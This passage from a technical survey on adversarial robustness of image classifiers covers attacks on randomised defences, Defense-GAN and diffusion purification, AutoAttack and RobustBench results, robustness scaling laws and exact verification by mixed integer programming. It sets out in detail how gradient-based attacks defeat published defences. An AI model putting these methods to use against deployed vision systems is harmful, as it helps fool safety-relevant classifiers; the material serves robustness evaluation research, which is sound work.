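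Each step then takes $k$ forward and backward passes instead of one. Suppose the true average gradient for some colour value is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3. One draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, the average of ten draws 85%, and the average of a hundred 99.96%. PGD uses only the sign, and it can still work when some signs are wrong because every step makes fresh draws and the errors tend to cancel.

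The attacker therefore needs to try only a sample of the 12,528 patterns, just as an opinion poll needs to reach only a sample of voters. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. They also found that ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random neurons. Its inventors had tested it only with single-step attacks.

Halving the error of the estimate takes four times as many draws. Doubling the scatter therefore makes each attack step take about four times as much compute. This is a modest gain for the defender, because extra randomness usually also reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

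### Counting success when the answer varies

Against a random defence, the same altered image may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If it has a 30% chance of fooling the defence on each attempt, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the image must fool the defence all ten times, the chance is about six in a million.

Athalye and colleagues also reported results under the ten-out-of-ten rule, which is the hardest for the attacker. Random resizing and padding still had 0.0% accuracy, so the attack had found changes that work under nearly every pattern. Accuracy for stochastic activation pruning rose from 0% to just under 10%. The right rule depends on whether the attacker can keep trying, like a spammer resending a message, or has only one chance, like someone who has to pass a camera once.

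Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, attacked three defences that randomise the input, including one of their own that adds noise to every pixel and then reduces the number of colours. BPDA and EOT defeated all three, but the attacks needed more steps or larger changes to the image when there was more randomness. Extra steps only add compute, whereas a need for larger changes means that some images have become safe from these attacks at the original bound.

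Sharad and colleagues suggest that random defences may be safe enough where the attacker has to work in real time, which could apply to someone altering a live video feed. This time limit gives no protection against an attacker who can prepare an image in advance.

### Defense-GAN and the loop the attacker can skip

Defense-GAN makes the gradient expensive with a long computation. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, start with a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. To classify an input $x$, the defence looks for the generated image closest to it,

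$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2,$$

and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. It finds $z^*$ with 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, which took about two thirds of a second per image on one graphics processor.

Samangouei and colleagues argued that a white-box attacker would have to differentiate through this loop. Each step depends on the one before, so the gradient of $z^*$ with respect to $x$ is a chain of 200 nested derivatives. They considered this prohibitive for long loops. Such chains are also unstable. If every step multiplied the gradient by 1.05, it would become about 17,000 times too large, while a factor of 0.95 would shrink it almost to zero.

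They supported the argument with an experiment on MNIST. Under a single-step attack, one classifier's accuracy was 94.7% with a 25-step loop and 98.8% with a 200-step loop. But longer loops also reconstruct clean images better. With the same change in loop length, another of their classifiers went from 92.7% to 98.6% accuracy under no attack. Better reconstructions therefore explain the gain under attack at least as well as a harder gradient does.

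Differentiating through the loop failed in practice. An attack with no limit on how much it could change an image fooled the strongest model on fewer than 5% of images. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign of a broken gradient, because an attacker who may change an image freely should always succeed.

They got around the loop by reparameterisation, which means searching over a different variable. The loop is meant to leave generated images alone, since the closest generated image to $G(z)$ is $G(z)$ itself. An attacker can therefore search directly over $z$ for a generated image that looks like $x$ and fools the classifier:

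$$\min_z\; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)).$$

The gradient now passes through the generator once and never enters the loop. The attack ran for 50,000 steps, which took under a minute per image. It always found an example that would fool a perfect version of Defense-GAN, with changes about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network.

Against the real loop, which shifts the attacker's image slightly, they had got no lower than 55% accuracy. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, closed the gap in a later revision of their paper by treating the imprecision as random noise and averaging over it:

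$$\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\ell'\!\left(G(z) + \sigma\,\tfrac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right)\right] \quad \text{such that} \quad \tfrac{1}{784}\|G(z)-x\|_2 \le 0.0051.$$

Here $\tau$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ sets how far the image moves, and $\ell'$ is high when the classifier scores a wrong digit above the right one. The attack looks for a generated image whose surroundings are also misclassified, so a small shift no longer corrects the classification. Accuracy fell to 3%, or 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. The bound is generous, since people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at around the straight-line change of about 4.0 that it allows, but the earlier attack had left accuracy at 55% under the same bound.

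### The claim for diffusion purification

Diffusion models revived the idea of cleaning images before classifying them. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove random noise from pictures, a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one in a defence called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the possibly adversarial image $x_a$:

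$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, not the perturbation bound, and $\alpha$ depends on the chosen amount of noise $t^*$ and is about 0.9 for CIFAR-10. If colour values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attacker limited to 8/255 can change a value by at most 0.063 on that scale. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps, most of which add a little fresh noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

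Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise can only bring the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of clean ones. This makes it plausible that noise removes adversarial changes, but it doesn't limit a white-box attacker, who can choose the changes most likely to survive purification. More noise also erases the image's content, so the defender can't keep adding it until the two distributions match.

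Testing DiffPure properly requires a gradient through all 100 steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values at every step, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs the same memory regardless of the number of steps. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors in solving that equation stay small. Nie and colleagues found that making the steps ten times smaller barely changed the measured accuracy.

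With 20 random draws per gradient, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra data, kept 65.2%. DiffPure also beat adversarial training on ImageNet. It needed no retraining of the classifier and no knowledge of the attack, so it looked like a substantial advance.

Nie and colleagues found that when the denoising steps added no fresh noise, accuracy under attack dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%, although accuracy on clean images hardly changed. They concluded that randomness makes the defence more robust, but it might also have weakened the attack.

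### What better gradients did to the claim

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with direct backpropagation through a shorter surrogate of the defence. The attacker can build this surrogate because a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. A processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could backpropagate through up to 20 denoising steps. The surrogate supplies only the gradient, and the finished image still has to fool the full defence.

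The table gives the accuracy of DiffPure under several attacks. The CIFAR-10 rows use a bound of 8/255 and the ImageNet rows 4/255.

| Dataset | Source | Gradient | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and Kim | Identity function (BPDA) | BPDA with averaging | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD with averaging | 74.4% |
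| CIFAR-10 | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 46.8% |
| ImageNet | Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 40.9% |
| ImageNet | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 20 steps, 20 draws | 38.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack lowered DiffPure's robustness 24 points below the original claim. Changing only the gradient and keeping AutoAttack lowered it by about 7 points. Changing only the search, from AutoAttack to PGD, would have made DiffPure look about 4 points more robust. PGD was the better attack only when it had a usable gradient, so most of the drop came from combining the two changes. More averaging can't explain the drop, because the original attack and the strongest one both used 20 draws. A changed success rule also doesn't explain the gaps between Lee and Kim's own results, because those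 results are averages over repeated runs.

The surrogate is an approximation, so these figures can't be used to compare exact gradients with the adjoint method. Another defence, SODEF, gives a cleaner comparison because its computation was short enough for exact backpropagation. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, SODEF kept 57.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for its underlying classifier alone, so the defence seemed to help. With exact gradients, SODEF kept only 49.3%, which means it had made the classifier easier to attack.

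The randomness of the denoising steps also mattered less once the gradients improved. In Lee and Kim's tests with the same amount of initial noise as DiffPure, a sampler that adds fresh noise kept 44.8% accuracy under attack, and one that does not kept 37.2%. With twice as many noising steps, both kept about 51%. Lee and Kim's set-up differed in other ways from that of Nie and colleagues, but the 31-point gap in the original paper was probably mostly due to a failure of the attack.

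BPDA, which had broken so many of the 2018 defences, was the weakest attack on DiffPure. The same thing happened with other purification defences on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP (an earlier relative of DiffPure) | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP (guided diffusion) | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.2% | 0.0% |

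The identity function approximates mild compression fairly well, but a diffusion model regenerates much of the fine detail. The substitute gradient is then probably a poor guide to which changes will survive purification.

GDMP steers the denoising so that the purified image resembles the input, but its results also show that this guidance can weaken the defence. With one similarity measure, guidance raised accuracy on clean images to 93.8% but reduced accuracy under attack from 38.4% to 6.9%. The guidance seems to preserve the attacker's changes along with the image content.

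### Removing the memory limit

Attackers can avoid the surrogate's approximation with gradient checkpointing, which recomputes values instead of storing them. During the forward pass, the program keeps only the image that enters each of the 100 denoising steps. For CIFAR-10, this is 100 images of 3,072 numbers each, or about one megabyte. To backpropagate, the program starts at the last step, recalculates that step's internal values from the stored image, computes the gradient, discards the values and moves to the previous step. Because the attacker simulated the noise, the program can reuse exactly the same random draws. Recomputing the values adds roughly one more forward pass of computation.

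*DiffAttack* (2023) used a segment-by-segment version of this idea. In addition to the loss that aims for a wrong final label, it added one that pushes the partly denoised images away from what they should be. This extra loss worked better when it covered denoising steps spread evenly along the chain than when it covered only the start or the end. The paper reports that the attack beat earlier adaptive attacks on diffusion purification by a large margin, and that a moderate amount of noise helps the defence.

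*ADBM* (2024) judged earlier tests of DiffPure still insufficient and tested it using PGD with full gradients, computed through checkpointing, and many steps and draws. It repeated the attack three times on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Further increasing the steps or draws did not break more images.

DiffPure's accuracy therefore plateaus like that of adversarially trained networks, and for this type of attack the plateau no longer depends on the attacker having too little memory or averaging too little. DiffPure's true accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is at most 46.8%, the lowest figure in the table for that dataset. That figure is far above the accuracy of an undefended network, so Lee and Kim's attack only partly broke the defence. But adversarially trained networks of the same design kept 63% to 66% under comparable tests, so purification lost its claimed lead.

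Combining purification with adversarial training did not help either. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Under Lee and Kim's attack, one such classifier kept 69.0% accuracy on its own and 58.2% behind a purifier, and doubling the number of noising steps lowered accuracy to 53.0%. Croce and colleagues had seen the same pattern in other defences that add computation at test time.

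The 46.8% figure also assumes that the attacker submits each image only once. The effect of ten attempts depends on how the failures are distributed. If 53% of the altered images always fooled DiffPure and the rest never did, ten attempts would work no better than one. If every image fooled it on 53% of draws, only about one in 2,000 would be classified correctly all ten times. A defender can reduce this risk by cleaning each image many times and combining the answers. Lee and Kim found that this left robust accuracy roughly unchanged, which suggests that resubmission would not bring it to zero against such a defender. However, repeated cleaning multiplies the computation needed for every classification.

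### Whether a thousandfold cost is a defence

An attack on DiffPure with 200 attack steps and 20 random draws per step needs 4,000 gradients per image. Computing them with a five-step surrogate takes 20,000 passes through the diffusion model, a thousand times as many passes as a 20-step attack makes through an undefended classifier. Computing exact gradients through all 100 diffusion steps would take 400,000 passes.

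An attack that takes a thousand times as long may still be practical. If the original attack takes a tenth of a second, the new one takes under two minutes. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All used two million gradients per image, and nobody doubts that it broke the defence. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack doesn't make a defence more robust. Their argument applies even here if someone is willing to wait, so a defence whose accuracy falls to zero under the slower attack has still been defeated.

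Security can still legitimately rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but the defender's own computation has to stay small. In the signature scheme of Garg and colleagues, one extra bit doubles the number of candidates a forger must try and adds almost no work for the defender. Purification lacks this advantage because its 100 denoising steps multiply the computation for an exact attack by about 100, and do the same for every ordinary classification. Only the extra random draws and attack steps fall on the attacker alone, and here they multiply the work by about 200. The attacker can also use a surrogate, while the defender has to run the whole process.

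Lee and Kim proposed a stronger purification defence, which cleans each image eight times in a row with increasing noise and combines ten such runs. It kept 55.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 9 points more than DiffPure. Each classification takes 4,700 denoising steps, and the attacks again used surrogates, so some of the gain may come from a less accurate gradient. Nie and colleagues had already said that DiffPure was too slow for real-time tasks, which are the tasks where Sharad and colleagues thought a time limit might protect a random defence.

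The computation each attack step requires may hinder evaluators more than attackers. An attacker may need to fool the system with only one image, but an evaluator has to attack hundreds to estimate accuracy. Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 test used 512 images and five runs, which took about ten million gradients, and a sample of that size still has a standard error of about 2 points. On ImageNet, they cut the attack from 200 steps to 20, so the small drop in accuracy there, from 40.9% to 38.7%, is weak evidence that DiffPure holds up better on larger images.

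## Public rankings: how much accuracy survives standard attacks

Researchers who attack a defence usually choose their own loss, budget and test images, which makes defences hard to compare. A public ranking solves this by running the same attacks with the same settings on every network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that needs no tuning and is used by the best-known ranking, RobustBench. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

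### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein blamed many inflated results on two features of PGD: its fixed step size and its usual loss.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole allowed box, and shrinks them when progress stalls. With a budget of 100 steps, it reviews progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a review if either condition holds:

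- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

For example, suppose the loss rose on only 12 of the 19 steps (63%) between the first two reviews. At a bound of 8/255, the step size would then drop from 16/255 to 8/255. After each halving, the search returns to the best point it has found, so the early steps explore the box and the later ones refine the best result. A larger budget lengthens both phases. Each step also adds a quarter of the previous movement.

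The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the network gives the correct class. If a defender multiplies all of a network's scores by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to 1 and the gradient becomes zero. Croce and Hein's alternative divides out the scale:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, $z_w$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores overall. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 2, the loss is −2/3, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when a wrong class scores highest.

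On 43 networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy. With the same budget, Auto-PGD left 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with the new loss. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy much more than changing the step size did.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** runs once for 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss** aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each.
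- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It also runs for 100 steps on each of nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack** ignores gradients and makes random changes, keeping those that help. It may query the network 5,000 times.

An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. An image that survives has withstood 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. (Yu and colleagues put the total at 4,900 steps, presumably because they counted differently.)

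Three of the four attacks fail badly on some networks. On k-Winners-Take-All, whose jagged loss makes gradients useless, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at 79.3%. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. All four together reduced it to 18.5%. When an attack that ignores gradients beats those that use them, the gradients are probably misleading.

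### Published defences under the same test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than published for all but one. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack left 52.84% accuracy, while the original paper had reported 52.81% after running PGD for 200 steps from 180 starting points. They also tested nine randomised networks, averaging 20 gradients per step, and found all nine less robust than reported.

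Most standard adversarially trained networks lost only a few points of accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, and Carmon and colleagues' fell from 62.5% to 59.5%. The larger falls were mostly in defences built on newer ideas that had seemed to beat adversarial training. One fell from a published accuracy of 66.9% to 26.9%.

AutoAttack's modest compute budget seems to be enough for ordinary networks. It left the pretrained network from Hendrycks and colleagues with 54.9% accuracy. Mosbach had earlier reduced that network's accuracy to 52.9% with about 50 times as many gradient steps, but sampling error could explain much of the difference.

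Proofs provide a stricter check on AutoAttack's results. Croce and Hein measured 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack on an MNIST network. A verifier had already certified 93.32%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. For a certified CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench lists 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% proved. But these networks were trained to make proofs easy, which may also make them easier to attack thoroughly, so the gap could be larger for other networks.

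### Plain PGD on ImageNet

On large images, plain PGD, a much simpler attack, does nearly as well as the full suite. Doldo and colleagues ran it for up to 1,000 steps, without restarts, on twelve defended networks from RobustBench. Its results were within 1 point of the full suite's on four of the five ImageNet networks. The gap was up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100.

Most of the 1,000 steps were unnecessary. Successful attacks on the ImageNet networks took a median of three steps and an average of under four. On four of the five networks, failed attacks entered a loop after about 80 to 100 steps on average.

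Doldo and colleagues also report that plain PGD often beats Auto-PGD, but their evidence looks unreliable. They report that the network from Carmon and colleagues kept 69.4% accuracy under Auto-PGD with 500 steps and five restarts. Croce and Hein had reduced the same network's accuracy to 61.7% with a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD using the same loss. A longer attack should not do 8 points worse, so the later experiment may contain an error.

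### Which networks RobustBench admits

A fixed suite of attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so RobustBench restricts the networks it ranks. A network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop before producing an output. These rules exclude defences like thermometer encoding, random resizing, Defense-GAN and DiffPure. RobustBench's maintainers argue that adaptive attacks take too long and can't be standardised, but that a standard attack can estimate robustness accurately if the networks meet such restrictions.

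They also accept adaptive attacks from other researchers. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, particularly invites them where AutoAttack flags that its own result may be too high. The table lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack, and ranks networks by the second figure.

This second figure matters most for methods that add a component to an existing adversarially trained network. One such method, MeanSparse, replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which creates flat stretches where the gradient is zero, much as rounding does. The table compares three MeanSparse networks and one SODEF network with the networks they were built from.

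| Component added | Dataset | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| SODEF | CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

In all four cases, the network with the added component seemed more robust than the original under AutoAttack but was less robust under a better attack. The attacks on MeanSparse used Auto-PGD with BPDA. The attack on SODEF was even simpler, combining AutoAttack with adversarial images made for the original network. Without these extra evaluations, a MeanSparse network would have ranked first on CIFAR-10.

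Such corrections are rare. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table had 99 entries, and stronger attacks than AutoAttack were on record for 16 of them. These attacks lowered accuracy by more than 2 points for four entries and by less than 0.4 points for the other twelve. Many of the remaining 83, though, have probably never been tested with an adaptive attack.

### The best results and where they came from

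The table below shows the leading results over time on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255. All but the last come from RobustBench, and the year given is the paper's.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | 500,000 extra unlabelled images |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | A much larger network |
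| 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 300 million synthetic images |
| 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% | A vision transformer with very long training |

The 2025 figure comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, who measured it themselves with AutoAttack. In April 2026, RobustBench's table did not include this network, and the 2024 network still ranked first.

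Every network in the table uses some form of adversarial training. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2023 paper, attributes part of the rise since 2017 to a better training loss, earlier stopping, more varied training images and a better network architecture. Extra data also helped a great deal. A network with the same architecture as the 2020 entry, trained by the same team without extra images, kept only 57.1% accuracy under attack.

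Robust accuracy on ImageNet, at a bound of 4/255, has risen at least as steeply. A network released in 2019 had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. Swin-L, a later adversarially trained transformer, had 78.2% clean accuracy and 59.3% under Doldo and colleagues' plain PGD attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack after adversarial training at the scale of a billion images.

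### How robustness grows with the defender's compute

Since larger networks and more data have helped so much, a defender might hope to solve the problem by training on a larger scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula that predicts the adversarial training loss. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, it is

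$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. It is the loss that would remain with unlimited scale.

According to the fit, the defender should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, so 100 times the compute should go towards roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as many images. Earlier record holders used networks too large for their datasets. With the same training compute as the 2023 entry in the table, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, and it kept 71.6% accuracy instead of 70.7%. With more compute, they trained the 2024 entry, which kept 73.7%.

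The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The paper's best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude. A small error in the fitted constants could greatly change the predicted ceiling or the compute needed to approach it.

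The formula also assumes the same kind of network and training as those it was fitted to. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it only to convolutional networks, whereas Wu and colleagues used a transformer, so this one better network does not show that the ceiling is wrong. The transformer's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.0% when Wu and colleagues trained it for five times as many passes, which suggests that scale still helps, but slowly.

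### Images that no longer show their labelled class

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the predicted ceiling was below 100% because some attacks change what an image shows. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the attacked versions, and the researchers also classified the originals.

The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and did about 25% worse on them than on the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the 727 invalid images, the attack had made the image look like another class, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The others showed no clear object.

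If people correctly labelled every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%. That is close to the ceiling from the scaling formula, but the agreement may be partly coincidence. The images were made to fool a network, so 90.5% does not measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. Three participants from the research team are also too few to establish a human limit.

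Fooling a network on an invalid image, one that people can no longer recognise, doesn't support the claim that attacks defeat every defence. About 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images seem to become invalid under attack at 8/255. Without them, the best network's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. A gap of 17 points remains, so these images explain only a small part of the network's failures.

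### What has held up, and for which attacks

A copy of the CIFAR-10 table from late 2020 lists 45 networks. By April 2026, accuracy under the best known attack had fallen for only one of them, k-Winners-Take-All, from 18.5% to 7.4%. The network from Mądry and colleagues was still at 44.0%, and the 2020 leader at 65.9%. The ranking is incomplete, since it omits Mosbach's lower figure for the pretrained network. But these networks are public and widely used, so a method that brought their accuracy close to zero would probably have become well known.

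This is good evidence against the claim that more steps and restarts defeat every defence. It is weaker evidence that no better attack exists, because the ranking would reflect one only if someone designed it and submitted the results. The best networks still fail on about a quarter of the test images, which is too many for a system that has to withstand a determined attacker.

A high rank also applies only to the changes its ranking allows. RobustBench has a separate CIFAR-10 table for $\ell_2$ changes of length up to 0.5. That rule lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 allows. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes an $\ell_2$ change of length 1.74, which is over the 0.5 limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a good score under one rule doesn't guarantee a good score under the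 other.

Some robustness carries over to kinds of change a network wasn't trained against. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks only against $\ell_\infty$ changes. Replacing the first stage of a transformer with a small stack of convolutions made it more robust to those changes, and improved its robustness to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes even more. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* also reports gains against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes. But these results also come from attacks, and a defender who needs protection against another kind of change has to test for it separately.

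## Exact search: attacks that find every adversarial example there is

On a small enough network, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example for each image or proves that none exists. Its results therefore show how many adversarial examples standard attacks miss, which rankings based on those attacks can't show.

### Turning a network into a mixed integer program

A verifier can't try every on-off pattern of a network's ReLUs, so it needs a way to rule out many patterns at once. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) did this by writing the search as a mixed integer program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

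The variables are the colour values of the altered image and the input and output of every unit. Linear constraints keep each colour value within $\epsilon$ of the original and describe the weighted sums between layers. A final constraint requires some wrong class to score above the correct one. The colour values in any solution are an adversarial example.

The ReLUs are the only part that isn't linear. Suppose a unit has input $z$ and output $h = \max(0, z)$, and that $z$ always lies between $l$ and $u$ for the allowed images. If $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, the unit is unstable, and the program describes it with an on-off variable $a$:

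$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 3$, setting $a = 0$ gives $h \le 0$ and $h \ge 0$, so the output is zero, and since $h \ge z$, the input can't be positive. Setting $a = 1$ gives $h \le z$ and $h \ge z$, so the output equals the input, and neither can be negative. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

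The solver first lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. This relaxation also allows outputs that the real unit can't produce. At $z = 1$ the real output is 1, but with $a = 0.6$ the relaxed unit may output up to 1.8. If the relaxed program has no solution, no adversarial example exists. If it does have a solution, the solver may need to branch, splitting the problem into one case with $a = 0$ and another with $a = 1$.

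A tiny network shows how this works. An attacker controls one number $t$ between −1 and 1. Two units compute $h_1 = \max(0, t)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, t - 0.5)$, and the correct class leads by

$$0.6 - h_1 + 2h_2.$$

In the relaxed problem, the lowest lead is −0.15, at $t = 0.5$, where the relaxation lets $h_1$ reach 0.75. The real network's lead there is 0.1, so this point isn't an adversarial example, and the solver splits on the first unit. When that unit is off, the lead is always 0.6. When it is on, $h_1$ equals $t$ and the lowest lead is 0.1. Both leads are positive, which proves that no attack can succeed. The solver never had to split on the second unit, so it examined two cases instead of four. If the lead had started at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the real network would have failed at $t = 0.5$ and the search could have stopped there.

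### Units that never change state

A unit needs an on-off variable only if some allowed change can switch it. Suppose a unit computes $0.5p - 0.3q + 0.2$, and the original image has $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.5$. With a bound of 0.1, the result always lies between 0.32 and 0.48. The unit stays on, so the program can replace it with $h = z$, which adds no branching. If the upper limit were below zero, the program could replace the unit with $h = 0$, also without branching.

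Tjeng and colleagues calculated these limits with interval arithmetic, as in this example, and used slower linear programs only where that didn't settle a unit's state. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 were unstable per image. For more than 95% of the test images, the solver finished without branching.

The perturbation bound makes this possible. When the verifier calculated the limits for all possible images instead of only those within the bound, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. The solver can also ignore any wrong class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest. On this network, that eliminated more than six of the ten labels on average.

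### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

Complete verifiers can also measure how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) first ran an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the closest image that gets a chosen wrong label. They then used Reluplex, the verifier that had proved properties of the aircraft networks, to look for a closer adversarial example.

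If the attack succeeded at a distance of 0.042, for example, the verifier could check for an adversarial example within 0.021. If there were none, it could check within 0.0315 next. Each check at least halves the remaining range, so about six checks find the minimum distance to within 0.001, the paper's precision.

They trained a small MNIST network, with three hidden layers of 24 units, once normally and once with adversarial training. Ten images with nine wrong labels each gave 90 cases per network. The table gives average $\ell_\infty$ distances for the cases that Reluplex finished.

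| Training | Finished | Timed out | Distance found by the attack | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 | 52 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial | 81 | 9 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

On both networks, the nearest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer to the original input than the one the attack found. Adversarial training therefore hadn't made the attack noticeably less accurate, which it would have done if it worked mainly by hiding adversarial examples from gradients.

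Some gaps were much larger, with the true minimum 30% or 40% closer, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. It reached the true minimum when its first step was a small one in that direction, but random first steps didn't help much, which suggests that restarts wouldn't have closed every gap.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether adversarial training made the network more robust by comparing the 35 cases where the search finished on both networks. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these are minimum distances, the increase holds against every possible attack. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training, by an average of 13%.

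The 35 cases leave out all those that were too hard for the verifier, so they aren't a random sample. Across all 90 cases, using the closest adversarial example found before any timeout, the average distance rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. But many of these distances, especially on the ordinary network, may be larger than the true minimum. Both calculations suggest a large real gain, though only on a tiny network and ten images.

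### Exact accuracy, and what PGD missed

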